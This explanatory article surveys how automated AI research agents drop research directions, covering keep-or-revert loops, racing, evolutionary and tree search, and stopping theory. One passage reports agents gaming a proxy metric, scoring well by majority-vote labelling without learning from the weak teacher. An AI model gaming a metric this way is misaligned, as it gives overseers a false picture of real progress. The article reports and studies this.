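# Automated pruning of research directions and the risk of premature abandonment

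## What does it mean for an automated search to drop a research direction?

An automated research system is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that proposes ideas, tests them by experiment and uses the results to decide what to test next. It can propose far more ideas than it has computing time to test, so it eventually has to stop working on some of them. A research direction is a group of ideas that share a mechanism or a question. For example, training a model mostly on examples that are easy for it is a direction that includes dozens of specific ideas about how to measure easiness and how many examples to keep. Pruning means ending a direction, or reducing its resources, by a rule or an automated judgement.

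Some research directions look bad for a long time before they look good, so a system that drops whatever has stopped improving may drop the one that would have mattered most. An older worry is that people and programs can put a lot of effort into ideas that will never work, and guarding against either mistake tends to make the other more likely.

### The research loop

Most automated research systems run a similar loop. The system proposes an idea, turns it into code, runs the code, gets a score, and uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a number of these systems, which differ mainly in what they repeatedly revise or test and in who or what grades the results. In autoresearch, released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2026, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small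 language model, and each edit is scored on a fixed measure of how well or how efficiently the model trains. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs an evolutionary search in which language models propose new programs and automatic tests evaluate them. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 also writes up its experiments as short papers, and the final grade came from human reviewers at a workshop.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a larger setup at the AI company Anthropic. Nine copies of the company's model Claude worked in parallel, each in its own isolated computing environment. They worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Each agent came up with hypotheses, wrote and ran its own experiments, sent its predictions to a remote server, received a score,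 and posted its findings to a forum that the other agents could read. Nobody prescribed the order of these steps.

An automated search prunes research directions whenever it chooses what to try next, because it is also choosing what to leave alone. It can drop a direction without a formal decision. If an agent moves to another direction and never comes back, the effect is the same as if a rule had eliminated the first one.

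### Experiment, implementation, direction

An automated search can drop an experiment, an implementation, or a whole research direction. An experiment is a single run with one set of settings. An implementation is the code and configuration that puts an idea into practice, and it may go through many runs. A direction is a family of related ideas, each of which can be implemented and tested. Dropping one run usually does little harm, but dropping a direction discards every idea in the family, including those nobody has thought of yet. The system scores only individual runs, so any verdict on a direction is an inference from those scores.

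Wen and colleagues give an example of how the inference goes wrong. A neural network learns by small corrections to its internal numbers, and the gradient determines the direction and size of each correction. With badly chosen settings, the gradients can explode, meaning that they grow until each correction damages the model. The model then scores worse than the weak teacher it was supposed to surpass. A search that looks only at scores might immediately abandon the whole direction, even though the settings caused the failure and the idea itself had not been tested. An agent that read the training logs would notice the exploding gradients, fix the settings and run the experiment again, and it might get a strong result.

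Wen and colleagues offer this example as an illustration from development work and did not count how often it happens, but anyone who has trained a neural network will recognise it. An ordinary coding bug can be worse, because it may leave no such trace. If the code mistakenly pairs each training example with its neighbour's label, training can run smoothly to the end and produce a poor model, with nothing alarming in the logs. Ten bad scores from ten runs of the same faulty code are hardly better evidence against the direction than one, since all ten runs share the fault.

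### Plateaus and proxy metrics

A search can wait for a plateau before dropping a direction, instead of dropping it at the first bad score. A plateau is a stretch of work in which the direction's measured score does not improve by more than a set amount. The number of attempts without improvement that a rule allows before it drops the direction is called its patience. The choice of both numbers is partly arbitrary. If the required improvement is smaller than the random variation between two identical runs, lucky reruns will count as progress, but if it is high, a direction that gains a little on every attempt will appear to have plateaued.

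The score is also a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that the search optimises in place of what its designers want. Wen and colleagues wanted a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and they used "performance gap recovered" as the proxy. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. This is a sensible proxy, but the agents still found ways to score well on it that had nothing to do with supervision. On a set of mathematics problems, for instance, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often right, so it could label solutions without learning anything from the weak teacher.

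Pruning by a proxy score can wrongly drop a direction in two ways. The direction may be making progress toward the designers' goal without raising its proxy score. Or another direction may exploit a quirk of the test and score so high that a rule comparing directions would cut those that don't exploit it. Both problems shrink when a research problem is what Wen and colleagues call outcome-gradable, meaning that it has a measurable result that can serve as the grade. They add that most current alignment research, the work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, is not outcome-gradable.

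### The two errors

Premature abandonment is dropping a direction when further work on it would have produced better results than the work that replaced it. Almost any direction would yield something if a team worked on it for long enough, so dropping one is a mistake only if the effort then goes to something worse. Over-persistence is the opposite error, continuing with a direction after the effort would have produced better results elsewhere.

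A made-up example shows the tradeoff between dropping good directions too early and wasting attempts on bad ones. Suppose a search has twenty directions. Nineteen are worthless, and in the other, each attempt has a one in four chance of raising the score. If the rule drops a direction after three failures in a row (a patience of three), it will drop the good direction before its first success about 42% of the time. Raising the patience to ten cuts that risk to about 6%, but the search then spends 190 attempts on the worthless directions instead of 57. If each attempt is a training run that takes hours, the extra attempts add substantial time and may use up the budget that the good direction needed.

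The thresholds for dropping a direction are hard to tune because persisting too long is easier to detect than stopping too early. If a search persists too long, the failed runs are in the log, and anyone can add up the resources they used. Premature abandonment leaves almost no evidence, because a dropped direction yields no further data.

A search that drops directions after poor early results corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. When a mediocre direction has a lucky start, the search gives it more work, and the new results soon bring the estimate down to where it belongs. A good direction with an unlucky start gets no more work, so its low estimate is never revised. The log will then appear to support the pruning rule, since every dropped direction has poor scores, but those scores would be there whether or not the rule was right. To find out, someone has to go back and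 work on the dropped directions, which uses the resources that pruning was supposed to save.

The same system can make both errors. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up their most ambitious ideas within hours and then stuck with weak ones for days.

### Exploration, exploitation and the bandit problem

A standard mathematical model for choices of this kind is the bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines, each with its own average payout rate. The gambler doesn't know the rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Each option in the model is called an arm.

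A gambler at a row of slot machines can use each coin to play the machine that looks best so far (exploitation) or to learn more about another one (exploration). A gambler who only exploits will settle on the first machine that happens to pay and may never discover a better one. By only exploring, the gambler would learn each machine's payout rate accurately but earn no more than the average across the row. Sensible strategies explore a lot at the start and less as the evidence comes in.

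Theorists compare strategies by their regret, which is how much less the gambler earns than someone who played only the best machine from the start. Over-persistence adds a little regret on each play for as long as it lasts, while premature abandonment of the best machine adds a little on every remaining play. A rule that permanently retires a machine after a fixed number of bad plays always has some chance of retiring the best one, and in an endless game the resulting losses never stop growing. Good strategies for endless games therefore keep returning to machines that look poor, but less and less often.

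Theorists use regret to evaluate strategies, but a gambler can't calculate it during play because that requires the best machine's true payout rate, which the gambler doesn't know. Likewise, an automated search can't tell that it has dropped a direction too early, because it doesn't know what that direction would have produced.

Research differs from the slot machines in at least two ways. A gambler cares about total winnings, but a research team often cares more about its best result and will accept ninety-nine failures if the hundredth attempt succeeds. The second difference is more troublesome. In the simplest bandit problem, a machine's payout rate stays the same however often the gambler plays it, while a research direction may produce nothing until someone has built the right tools or found the right settings, and then produce good results.

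### How much research AI now does

Until recently this was mostly a question about people, who did nearly all the research. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for AI companies to show outsiders how much of their research AI performs. According to Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August. AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it ran fully autonomously.

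"Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Because Anthropic's own model rated its share of the work, the 26% figure is best treated as rough. But the same index was under 1% in February, and a steady bias in the ratings would not explain the rise.

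OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, and published its latest figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the same months. Performance also varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

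The nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found, according to The Rundown AI, that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and it judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

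OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) comes closest to measuring who decides to drop a direction, though it doesn't measure this directly. It sorts the work of OpenAI's agents into six phases, the first of which is deciding "what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate". High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI said that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

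That is only partly reassuring, because volume of text is a poor measure of influence here. An experiment that took thousands of lines to build can be abandoned in one sentence. An agent with an eight-hour task may also discard many approaches before any person looks at the result, and that person then sees mostly the approaches it kept. Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Agreement with a person is an awkward standard for pruning, though, since the person may be the one giving up too early.

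## Which rules do automated systems use to drop a direction?

Few automated research systems have an explicit rule for dropping a direction. Most drop directions as a result of how they choose the next experiment. Some do this after a run of failures, some race several candidates against each other, and others use evolutionary search, use tree search, or leave the decision to a language model. These systems differ in how much evidence they collect on a direction before dropping it, and in whether they can return to it later.

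### Patience rules and keep-or-revert loops

The simplest rule is to drop a change the first time it fails to help. In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent trains a small language model for five minutes after each edit and checks a single score, the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves, and otherwise goes back to the previous version and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, got 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain from one night's run.

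*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents under identical conditions. Its version of autoresearch stores only the current best code, with no record of alternative versions or failed edits. It therefore drops an edit after one failure and has no rule for dropping a direction. After a failed edit, the language model that proposes the next one may stay with the same family of ideas or switch to another.

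A keep-or-revert loop has trouble finding changes that help only in combination. Suppose a new architecture beats the old one, but only with a lower learning rate, and either change alone lowers the score. The agent will revert each change it tries separately, so it can find the improvement only by making both in one edit. *CaliMem* (2026) describes a related problem in an agent that chose which half of a dataset of cells to train a model on. By its sixth attempt, the agent had raised the score from 61.30 to 67.53, mostly by adjusting how many cells of each kind to keep. But it kept refining that strategy without reconsidering it, and ended at a local optimum, a point where every small change lowers the score although a better solution exists elsewhere.

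A higher patience makes a system less likely to drop a direction that could still produce improvements. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of finding one. The chance of five straight misses is 0.8^5, or 33%, so a patience of five would drop the direction before its first success a third of the time. A patience of fourteen would do so about 4% of the time. But the count of misses restarts after every success, so the direction faces the same risk again before each new improvement. If it needs ten improvements to overtake its rivals, a patience of five would drop it before the tenth 98% of the time, and a patience of fourteen would do so 36% of the time.

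Zou and colleagues built a patience rule into an agent called AdaptiveSearch. The agent starts with the keep-or-revert loop and tracks its best score so far, on a scale where a gain of 1 would, for most tasks, span the whole range from the worst possible result to the best. From step 51 onwards, it calculates the average gain per step over the last 50 steps. If that average is 0.0005 or less, the agent permanently leaves the loop and widens its search. It starts up to three branches from the best versions of the code, and the first idea on each branch has to use a different mechanism from the others.

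The threshold is more demanding than it looks. An average gain of 0.0005 per step adds up to 0.025 over 50 steps, or 2.5 percentage points on a task scored by accuracy, so an agent that gained two points in its last 50 steps would count as stalled. On one image-recognition task, none of the six original agents gained more than 1.4 points on average over a whole run, so the rule would probably fire at the first check, however well the search was going.

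Each agent had three runs on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 attempts per run. AdaptiveSearch gained 0.208 on average, against 0.193 for AI Scientist-v2 and 0.192 for autoresearch, which is a small lead for three runs per task. On the nine tasks where improvements were easiest to find, autoresearch came first with 0.349. On the nine where they were rarest, it came sixth of seven with 0.035, about half of AdaptiveSearch's 0.071. So autoresearch's rule of dropping changes at the first failure works well when good changes are common. But Zou and colleagues could sort the tasks only after the runs, using the agents' own results, so a team starting on a new problem won't know which kind it has.

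Based on three runs per condition, *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) also recommends keep-or-revert with early stopping for tuning the settings of machine-learning models. In one of its tests, every variant ended up with similar settings, whichever rule it used to accept or reject changes, because the language model proposed only a narrow range of changes. No run found a qualitatively different solution. Waiting longer before dropping a direction can't preserve unusual ideas if the model never proposes any.

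To apply patience to a whole direction, a system must also be able to tell which direction each attempt belongs to. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) compares three systems that redesign AI agents. Two of them, ADAS and AFlow, keep no record of which kinds of change they have tried or whether one kind has stopped helping, and ADAS arrived at the same score in six iterations. The third, KDLoop, labels each proposal by the part of the design it changes and uses the labelled history to redirect the search after a stall. Its most-tried kind of change made up 38% of its attempts, compared with 60% for ADAS and 43% for AFlow. KDLoop still has to judge whether a plateau calls for more refinement or a change of direction, because the labels don't determine how long to wait.

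### Races between candidates

A patience rule compares a direction's results with its own earlier results, while a racing rule compares several directions after equal amounts of work and drops those that are behind. Engineers use racing rules mostly for tuning, to choose a model's settings without training every candidate to the end.

Successive halving, a standard example, gives every candidate the same small budget, ranks them by score, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for each survivor, and repeats until one is left. Every round uses the same total budget, since half as many candidates get twice as much each.

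Suppose a search starts with eight directions and gives each surviving direction 1, 2 and then 4 units of work over three rounds, for running totals of 1, 3 and 7. The scores below are invented, and those in brackets are what direction H would have scored if the search had kept it.

| Direction | After 1 unit | After 3 units | After 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| B | 9 | 15 | 19 |
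| C | 8 | 12 | dropped |
| D | 7 | 10 | dropped |
| E, F, G | 6, 5, 4 | dropped | dropped |
| H | 3 | dropped (16) | dropped (40) |

The rule drops H in the first round and ends up with B, which scores 19, although H would have scored 40 with the same amount of work. The whole search uses 24 units of work. If it had split them evenly, each direction would have received three units and H would have been narrowly ahead with 16. Because 16 is less than 19, anyone who compared the two methods by their final scores would conclude that successive halving had worked better. They would have to put four more units of work into H to find out otherwise.

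Hyperband partly addresses this by running successive halving several times with different opening budgets, so that one race starts many candidates on very little and another starts a few candidates on much more. A race that gave each direction three units before the first cut would have kept H. However, the races with larger opening budgets have fewer candidates, and a slow starter benefits only if it happens to be in one of them.

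Google built the median stopping rule into its tuning service Vizier. At each checkpoint, the rule averages each completed run's scores up to that point, and it stops the current run if its best score so far is below the median of those averages. This rule would also stop H if the other seven directions had already finished, because their median after one unit would be 7 and H would have 3.

Racing rules rely on early rankings to predict final ones. That is often reasonable in tuning, where the candidates are copies of one model with different settings. Research directions vary much more. One may need a single changed number, while another needs a week of building tools before it produces a meaningful score, so an equal budget favors the first.

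Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same research agent on the same task levelled off at very different scores. On one programming task, eight runs ended with scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and each run tended to keep refining the kind of solution it had settled on early. Their method starts four copies of the agent, gives each about 6% of the total budget, and keeps only the copy with the best score. That copy works alone until a third of the budget is used. The system then makes four new copies, which inherit that copy's files but not its conversation history, and selects one in the same way. It does this once more when two thirds of the budget is used.

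By those figures, the nine losing copies use about 54% of the budget. The method still averaged 0.78 across 13 tasks, with each task's results scaled to between 0 and 1, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs. Part of the gain came from clearing the conversation history. On the eleven shorter tasks, racing alone scored 0.57, and racing with a cleared history scored 0.71. In one run on a packing puzzle, three of the new copies kept the existing approach, while the fourth switched to a different one, won the race and finished at 93.9, against a median of 84.6 for single runs. Fork-and-flush had the best average on every task except a cryptanalysis problem, where a single uninterrupted run did better.

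Cai and colleagues hold their races on a fixed schedule because they consider plateau detection fragile. The system therefore doesn't have to decide when a search has stalled, but it still picks the winner by the best score after a short period of work. A copy that spent its 6% preparing for a better approach would probably lose, and the system would discard its files.

### Evolutionary search with archives and separate populations

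An evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead of a single current best. A language model takes one or more existing programs as parents and writes a modified version. An automatic test scores the new program, which joins the population if its score is high enough. The search drops a direction when no program based on it remains in the population, or when it stops choosing such programs as parents.

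One apparently good program can quickly take over the population, and its descendants then crowd out everything else. *OR-Agent* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "population ruin". The program may later turn out to be broken, for instance because it runs out of time on some inputs, and by then the alternatives are gone.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 to look for new mathematical constructions, reduced the risk of dropping a direction too early by dividing its programs into separate populations, called islands, and having programs compete only within their own island. Every few hours, the system emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. An unusual idea therefore had a few hours before it had to compete with ideas from other islands.

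AlphaEvolve combines islands with an archive designed to preserve different kinds of program. Zou and colleagues tested OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve's published design. Each of its islands has a five-by-five grid, with program length on one axis and a measure of how much the program's text differs on the other. Each cell holds the best program so far with those features, and a new program has to beat only the one in its own cell. A weak but unusual program can therefore survive for the whole run. It may rarely be chosen as a parent, though, because OpenEvolve picks 70% of parents from a list of top scorers, 20% at random from the island, and 10% from the island with odds that rise with the score.

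The grid also sorts programs by features that may have little to do with the ideas in them. Two programs of similar length can compete for one cell even if they rely on different mechanisms, so the grid may drop one of those mechanisms. A long and a short version of the same idea can each occupy a cell. In the comparison by Zou and colleagues, OpenEvolve produced the most distinct clusters of code relative to its number of attempts, but its attempts stayed closest to the starting code, and it finished fourth of six.

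*Organon* (2026) describes an agent that repaired its own selection rule during a run on a programming-contest problem. After 19 candidates, the agent found that selection put about 90% of its weight on the single best program, and that several parents had each been used in three or more unsuccessful attempts. It began to demote those parents, in effect adding a patience rule. Later, eight nearly identical programs took up six of eight attempts, and an attempt outside that group produced the largest gain of the run. The agent then added an exploration mode for untried topics. Its selection log later showed that this mode had been running without any topics, because the code couldn't parse the format of the topic labels. Without that log, the search could have continued to neglect untried topics while appearing to explore them.

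### Tree search

A tree search keeps every version it has tested as a node in a tree. At each step, the system selects a node, modifies it, tests the new version and adds that version as a child node, so a line of work forms a branch. If the system never selects a node from a branch again, work on that branch stops, even though nothing has closed it.

AI Scientist-v2, as Zou and colleagues ran it, divides its budget into four stages: 10% for a basic implementation, 20% for tuning, 50% for creative research and 20% for ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. Within a stage, it always extends the node with the best score. A language model records earlier successes and failures in a journal, which the system includes in its instructions for writing new code. But the journal doesn't affect which node the system extends next, so a note about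 why a branch failed can't make the system return to that branch.

Some tree searches give neglected branches a bonus. AIRA, another of the six agents, uses a rule called UCT, which selects the branch with the highest value of

m + c × √(ln N / n)

where m is the branch's average score, n is the number of experiments on that branch, N is the number of experiments so far in total, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks when a branch gets work and grows slowly while others get it. Suppose c is 0.3 and there are two branches, one with a steady average of 0.6 and one with an average of 0.3 after three experiments. The weaker branch will get its fourth experiment only when the total has passed ninety. Given unlimited time, UCT returns to every branch again and again. With a budget of 100 experiments, this branch gets one more try than it would have if the system had closed it. AIRA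 finished last in the comparison, so the bonus was evidently not enough to make up for whatever else held it back.

OR-Agent, which designs solution methods for problems such as routing vehicles and packing boxes, closes a branch after one batch of new ideas fails to improve on it. Each round starts from one or more earlier programs in a shared database. The system takes the unfinished node with the best score, generates several new ideas from it, tests them, and keeps only those that improve on it. If none does, it marks the node as finished. The round ends when every node is finished.

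OR-Agent softens this rule by not requiring the first ideas in a round to beat the program they started from. It also has a separate agent debug and refine each idea, so a simple bug is less likely to cause the system to drop it. Every solution stays in the database, so a later round can start from one that an earlier round dropped. How often that happens depends on a setting that ranges from nearly random selection to a strong preference for top scorers. When Liu and colleagues kept the total budget fixed and varied how deeply the system pursued each idea, both deeper and shallower searches did worse than the default.

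A low score can come from a bad idea or a bad implementation, and selection by score alone doesn't distinguish them. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, try to do so with a system called ARTS. A language model receives an outline of the whole search tree and can open any node to read its code, training curves and output. A second model writes the code. If the first model attributes a failure to the implementation, the next experiment keeps the idea and corrects the fault, but if it attributes the failure to the idea, the search can move on.

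One of their examples is a task based on recordings of brain activity. A neural network that treated the recordings as images reached an error of 0.557, and two modifications raised the error to 0.702 and 0.565. AIRA switched to hand-crafted features after such setbacks, and its follow-ups to those ended with errors of 4.08 and 9.43. ARTS read the logs of the two failed modifications and found that the error had still been falling when training stopped. It concluded that the networks needed more training, kept working on them, and eventually reduced the error to 0.467.

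On a maze task, AIRA's first attempt gave the player a form of memory and scored 48.04. AIRA then added larger networks, which made training unstable. Scores fell to around 20, and it dropped the memory approach. A version of ARTS later used memory to reach 53.0, slightly above the best human solution at 52.5.

Juneja and colleagues picked these cases to show the method at its best, so the overall results are a fairer test. With eight hours per run and three runs per task, ARTS had the best automated result on 16 of 22 tasks. It typically trailed for the first hour or two, and a racing rule that compared methods at that point would have dropped it. Reading the logs probably explains only part of its lead, since ARTS also studies each task before starting and deliberately samples less obvious ideas. Removing either feature made results much worse on the two tasks where the researchers tried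 it.

### Judgement by a language model

A language model can also end a direction outright. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes a system design called Zetema, in which the model can terminate a branch as well as run code, request a measurement or reformulate the problem. Even without a plateau in the score, the model can end a branch because no feasible experiment would settle the question, the original effect fails to replicate, the risk outweighs the expected value, or another line of work looks more informative. Zetema can also archive a branch and restore it if new evidence changes the assessment, and it keeps a record of rejected branches.

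Zetema can prune an idea before testing it. Its Research World Model predicts a proposed experiment's result, cost and risk, and the system uses these predictions to decide whether to run the experiment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an overly conservative model could suppress unusual but valid experiments. They sensibly propose reserving some resources for uncertain ideas and running small pilots when the predictions are unreliable. But blocked experiments produce no results that could correct the predictions, so a lot depends on how large that reserve is.

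A model that judges when to drop a direction can use far more information than a score provides, but its standards are harder to check. Anyone who assumes a success rate can work out a patience rule's error rate with simple arithmetic. No such calculation is possible for a model that reads a log and decides when to stop, and there is some evidence that models stop too soon. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent that judged its own work tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. The researchers added an outside loop that could prevent it from finishing. In one run, the agent tried to stop at a candidate whose score differed from the baseline by no more than random noise, and the loop made it continue. In another, the loop made it test combinations it had skipped. None was better than the baseline,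 so the agent still kept the baseline, but with stronger evidence for doing so.

The table compares the rules by what triggers a cut, what evidence they use, and whether a dropped direction can return.

| Rule and example | Trigger | Evidence used | Can the direction return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-or-revert (autoresearch) | One attempt without improvement | Latest score and best score so far | Only if the model proposes it again |
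| Patience (AdaptiveSearch) | Too little gain over a set number of attempts | The search's own score history | Yes, since new branches start from its best code |
| Racing (successive halving, fork-and-flush) | A lower score than rivals after equal work | Scores at a fixed point | No, unless a new race includes it |
| Evolution (AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve) | Better programs replace it or crowd it out as a parent | Scores and features such as code length | Yes, while a copy survives |
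| Tree search by score (AI Scientist-v2, AIRA) | Other nodes keep ranking higher | Scores; in AIRA, also the amount of past work | Yes, if its rank improves |
| Tree search with closed nodes (OR-Agent) | No new idea improves on the node | Scores of one batch of ideas | Yes, in a later round |
| Tree search with log reading (ARTS) | The model blames the idea and not the code | Code, logs and scores | Yes, from any node |
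| Explicit termination (Zetema) | The model decides that further work isn't worthwhile | The full research record | Yes, from the archive |

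## When is it rational to stop, and how often will stopping be a mistake?

Economists and statisticians have worked out when an ideally rational searcher should drop an option, at least in simple cases. In the simplest case, a research direction has a fixed but unknown quality, and work on it reveals that quality without improving it. Directions that improve with effort need different mathematics. Even in the simplest case, the best possible rule drops some good directions, and we can calculate how many.

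### Noisy scores

Suppose the true average scores of two directions differ by Δ points, and single runs of either one vary around its average with a standard deviation of σ. After n runs of each, the better direction will have the lower average with probability

Φ(−Δ / (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the true gap is 1 point and the noise is 2 points, the better direction looks worse 36% of the time after one run each, 27% after three, 13% after ten and 5% after 22. Three runs per task is what Zou and colleagues gave each agent in their comparison, and it is a common choice because runs are expensive.

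The number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the gap. With a gap of half a point, reducing the chance of error to 5% takes 87 runs of each direction. More rivals also raise the chance of error, since any of them might get lucky. If one direction is a point better than nineteen equal rivals, it will have the highest average only 19% of the time after three runs each, and 67% of the time after 22.

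The errors are at least most common when each one loses little. With three runs each and the same noise, a gap of 0.1 points gives the wrong answer 48% of the time, but the searcher loses only 0.1 points. With a gap of 4 points, the wrong answer comes up less than 1% of the time. The average loss is greatest for gaps in between, a little over 1 point in this example, because an error there loses a meaningful amount and noise still causes errors fairly often.

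Statisticians call this kind of choice best-arm identification. The aim is to find the best option, and what the searcher earns along the way doesn't count. In one version, which is the setting for successive halving, the searcher has a fixed budget and tries to minimize the chance of error. In the other, the searcher picks an acceptable chance of error and tries to reach it with as few runs as possible.

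Successive elimination is a standard method for keeping the chance of error at a chosen level. It runs every surviving option once per round and drops an option only when its average is behind the leader's by more than a safety margin. The margin shrinks as runs accumulate, but it has to stay wide enough to allow for repeated checking. In the example with a 1-point gap, if the searcher checks after every round, the better direction has a 59% chance of being behind at some point, even though it pulls ahead in the end. A rule with no margin would drop it the first time it fell behind.

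Checking often is still worthwhile if the margin is right. Suppose the searcher adds up each direction's scores and drops one when its total is 12 points behind. With the same gap and noise, this rule drops the better direction about 3% of the time and takes about 13 runs of each on average, while a fixed comparison needs 22 runs to get to 5%. The rule saves runs by stopping early when the evidence is lopsided. But choosing 12 as the margin required knowing the size of the gap. If the gap were half a point, the same rule would drop the better direction about 15% of the time, so a searcher who doesn't know the gap has to use a larger margin, which takes more runs.

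### Waiting for a breakthrough

Some directions have no gradually rising score to average. They produce nothing until something works. A simple model of this has two kinds of direction: a good one yields a breakthrough at a constant rate λ, and a bad one never does. If the searcher starts with a belief p0 that the direction is good, the belief after time t without a breakthrough is

p = p0·e^(−λt) / (p0·e^(−λt) + 1 − p0)

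Each week without a breakthrough is weak evidence that the direction is bad. The searcher's belief that the direction is good falls but never reaches zero, so no amount of failure proves it hopeless. The reason to stop is instead the cost of continuing. If a breakthrough is worth V and a week of work costs c, another week is worth it as long as pλV is greater than c.

In one example, a direction has a 50% chance of being good, and a good one takes ten weeks on average to pay off (λ = 0.1 a week). The prize is worth 100 and each week costs 1. The searcher should stop when the estimated chance that the direction is good falls to 10%, after about 22 weeks without a payoff. By then, 11% of good directions have produced nothing, and the searcher drops them.

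Of a thousand such directions, 500 would be good, and about 444 of those would produce a breakthrough before the searcher stopped. The searcher would drop the other 56 along with the 500 bad ones. Spending one more week on each of the 556 would take 556 weeks of work and produce about 5.3 breakthroughs, worth roughly 530 weeks. Dropping the 56 would be a mistake in hindsight, but telling them apart from the bad ones would take more work than they are worth. The number of good directions lost is therefore not enough to show that a pruning rule is bad.

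The share of good directions lost depends heavily on how slowly they pay off. In the table, only the average time a good direction takes to pay off changes, while the prize, cost and starting belief stay the same.

| Average time to a breakthrough, if the direction is good | Belief at which to stop | Time at which to stop | Good directions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 5% | 15 weeks | 5% |
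| 10 weeks | 10% | 22 weeks | 11% |
| 20 weeks | 20% | 28 weeks | 25% |
| 40 weeks | 40% | 16 weeks | 67% |

Slower directions deserve more patience only up to a point. A direction that takes 40 weeks should get less time than one that takes ten. Work on it is barely worth its cost even at the start, so a little disappointment is enough to justify stopping. Yet a direction known to be good would still be well worth pursuing at this speed, with a prize of 100 for an expected cost of 40. The rational searcher abandons two thirds of these good directions because it can't identify them.

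Good directions are also often abandoned when they start as long shots. If the searcher initially gives a direction a 20% chance of being good, instead of 50%, and good directions take ten weeks on average, the searcher should stop after about eight weeks and will lose 44% of the good ones. Raising the prize to 1,000 extends the stopping time to 32 weeks and reduces the loss to 4%. A rule that gives every direction the same amount of time will therefore stop ambitious directions too early or modest ones too late.

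These calculations also assume that the searcher knows λ. If good directions take 20 weeks on average but the searcher thinks they take 10, it will stop at 22 weeks and drop a third of the good directions.

*Learning When to Quit* (2018) tries to estimate such losses from real decisions by fitting a model of experimentation to proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It estimates that 60% of the proposals were publishable but that only a third of those survived review. If no unpublishable proposals got through, half of the abandoned proposals were publishable. Nobody observed the proposals' quality directly, so the estimate depends on the model being accurate, but a loss of two thirds is far above the 11% in the example with a ten-week wait.

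### When a breakthrough keeps paying

In the example, a breakthrough brings one prize and ends the search. But a success often opens up a line of work that keeps yielding rewards, and then a searcher should persist for longer. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) is the standard treatment. In its model, a searcher divides time between a safe option, which yields a steady amount s, and a risky one. If the risky option is bad, it yields nothing. If it is good, it yields lump sums at random times, at rate λ, worth g per unit of time on average.

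A short-sighted searcher would leave the risky option when its expected payoff, gp, fell below s. A searcher who looks ahead will put up with a lower payoff for a while, because the first lump sum would prove that the option is good and the searcher could then use it for ever. Cripps and colleagues show that the best policy is to stop at the belief

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

where μ = r/λ and r is the discount rate, the rate at which the searcher marks down future payoffs. With s = 1, g = 10 and λ = 0.1 a week, the short-sighted searcher stops at a belief of 10%, as in the earlier example. One who discounts the future at 1% a week stops at 1%. Starting from a belief of 50%, that means persisting for 46 weeks instead of 22 and losing 1% of good options instead of 11%. At a discount rate of 10% a week, the searcher stops after 29 weeks and loses just under 6%.

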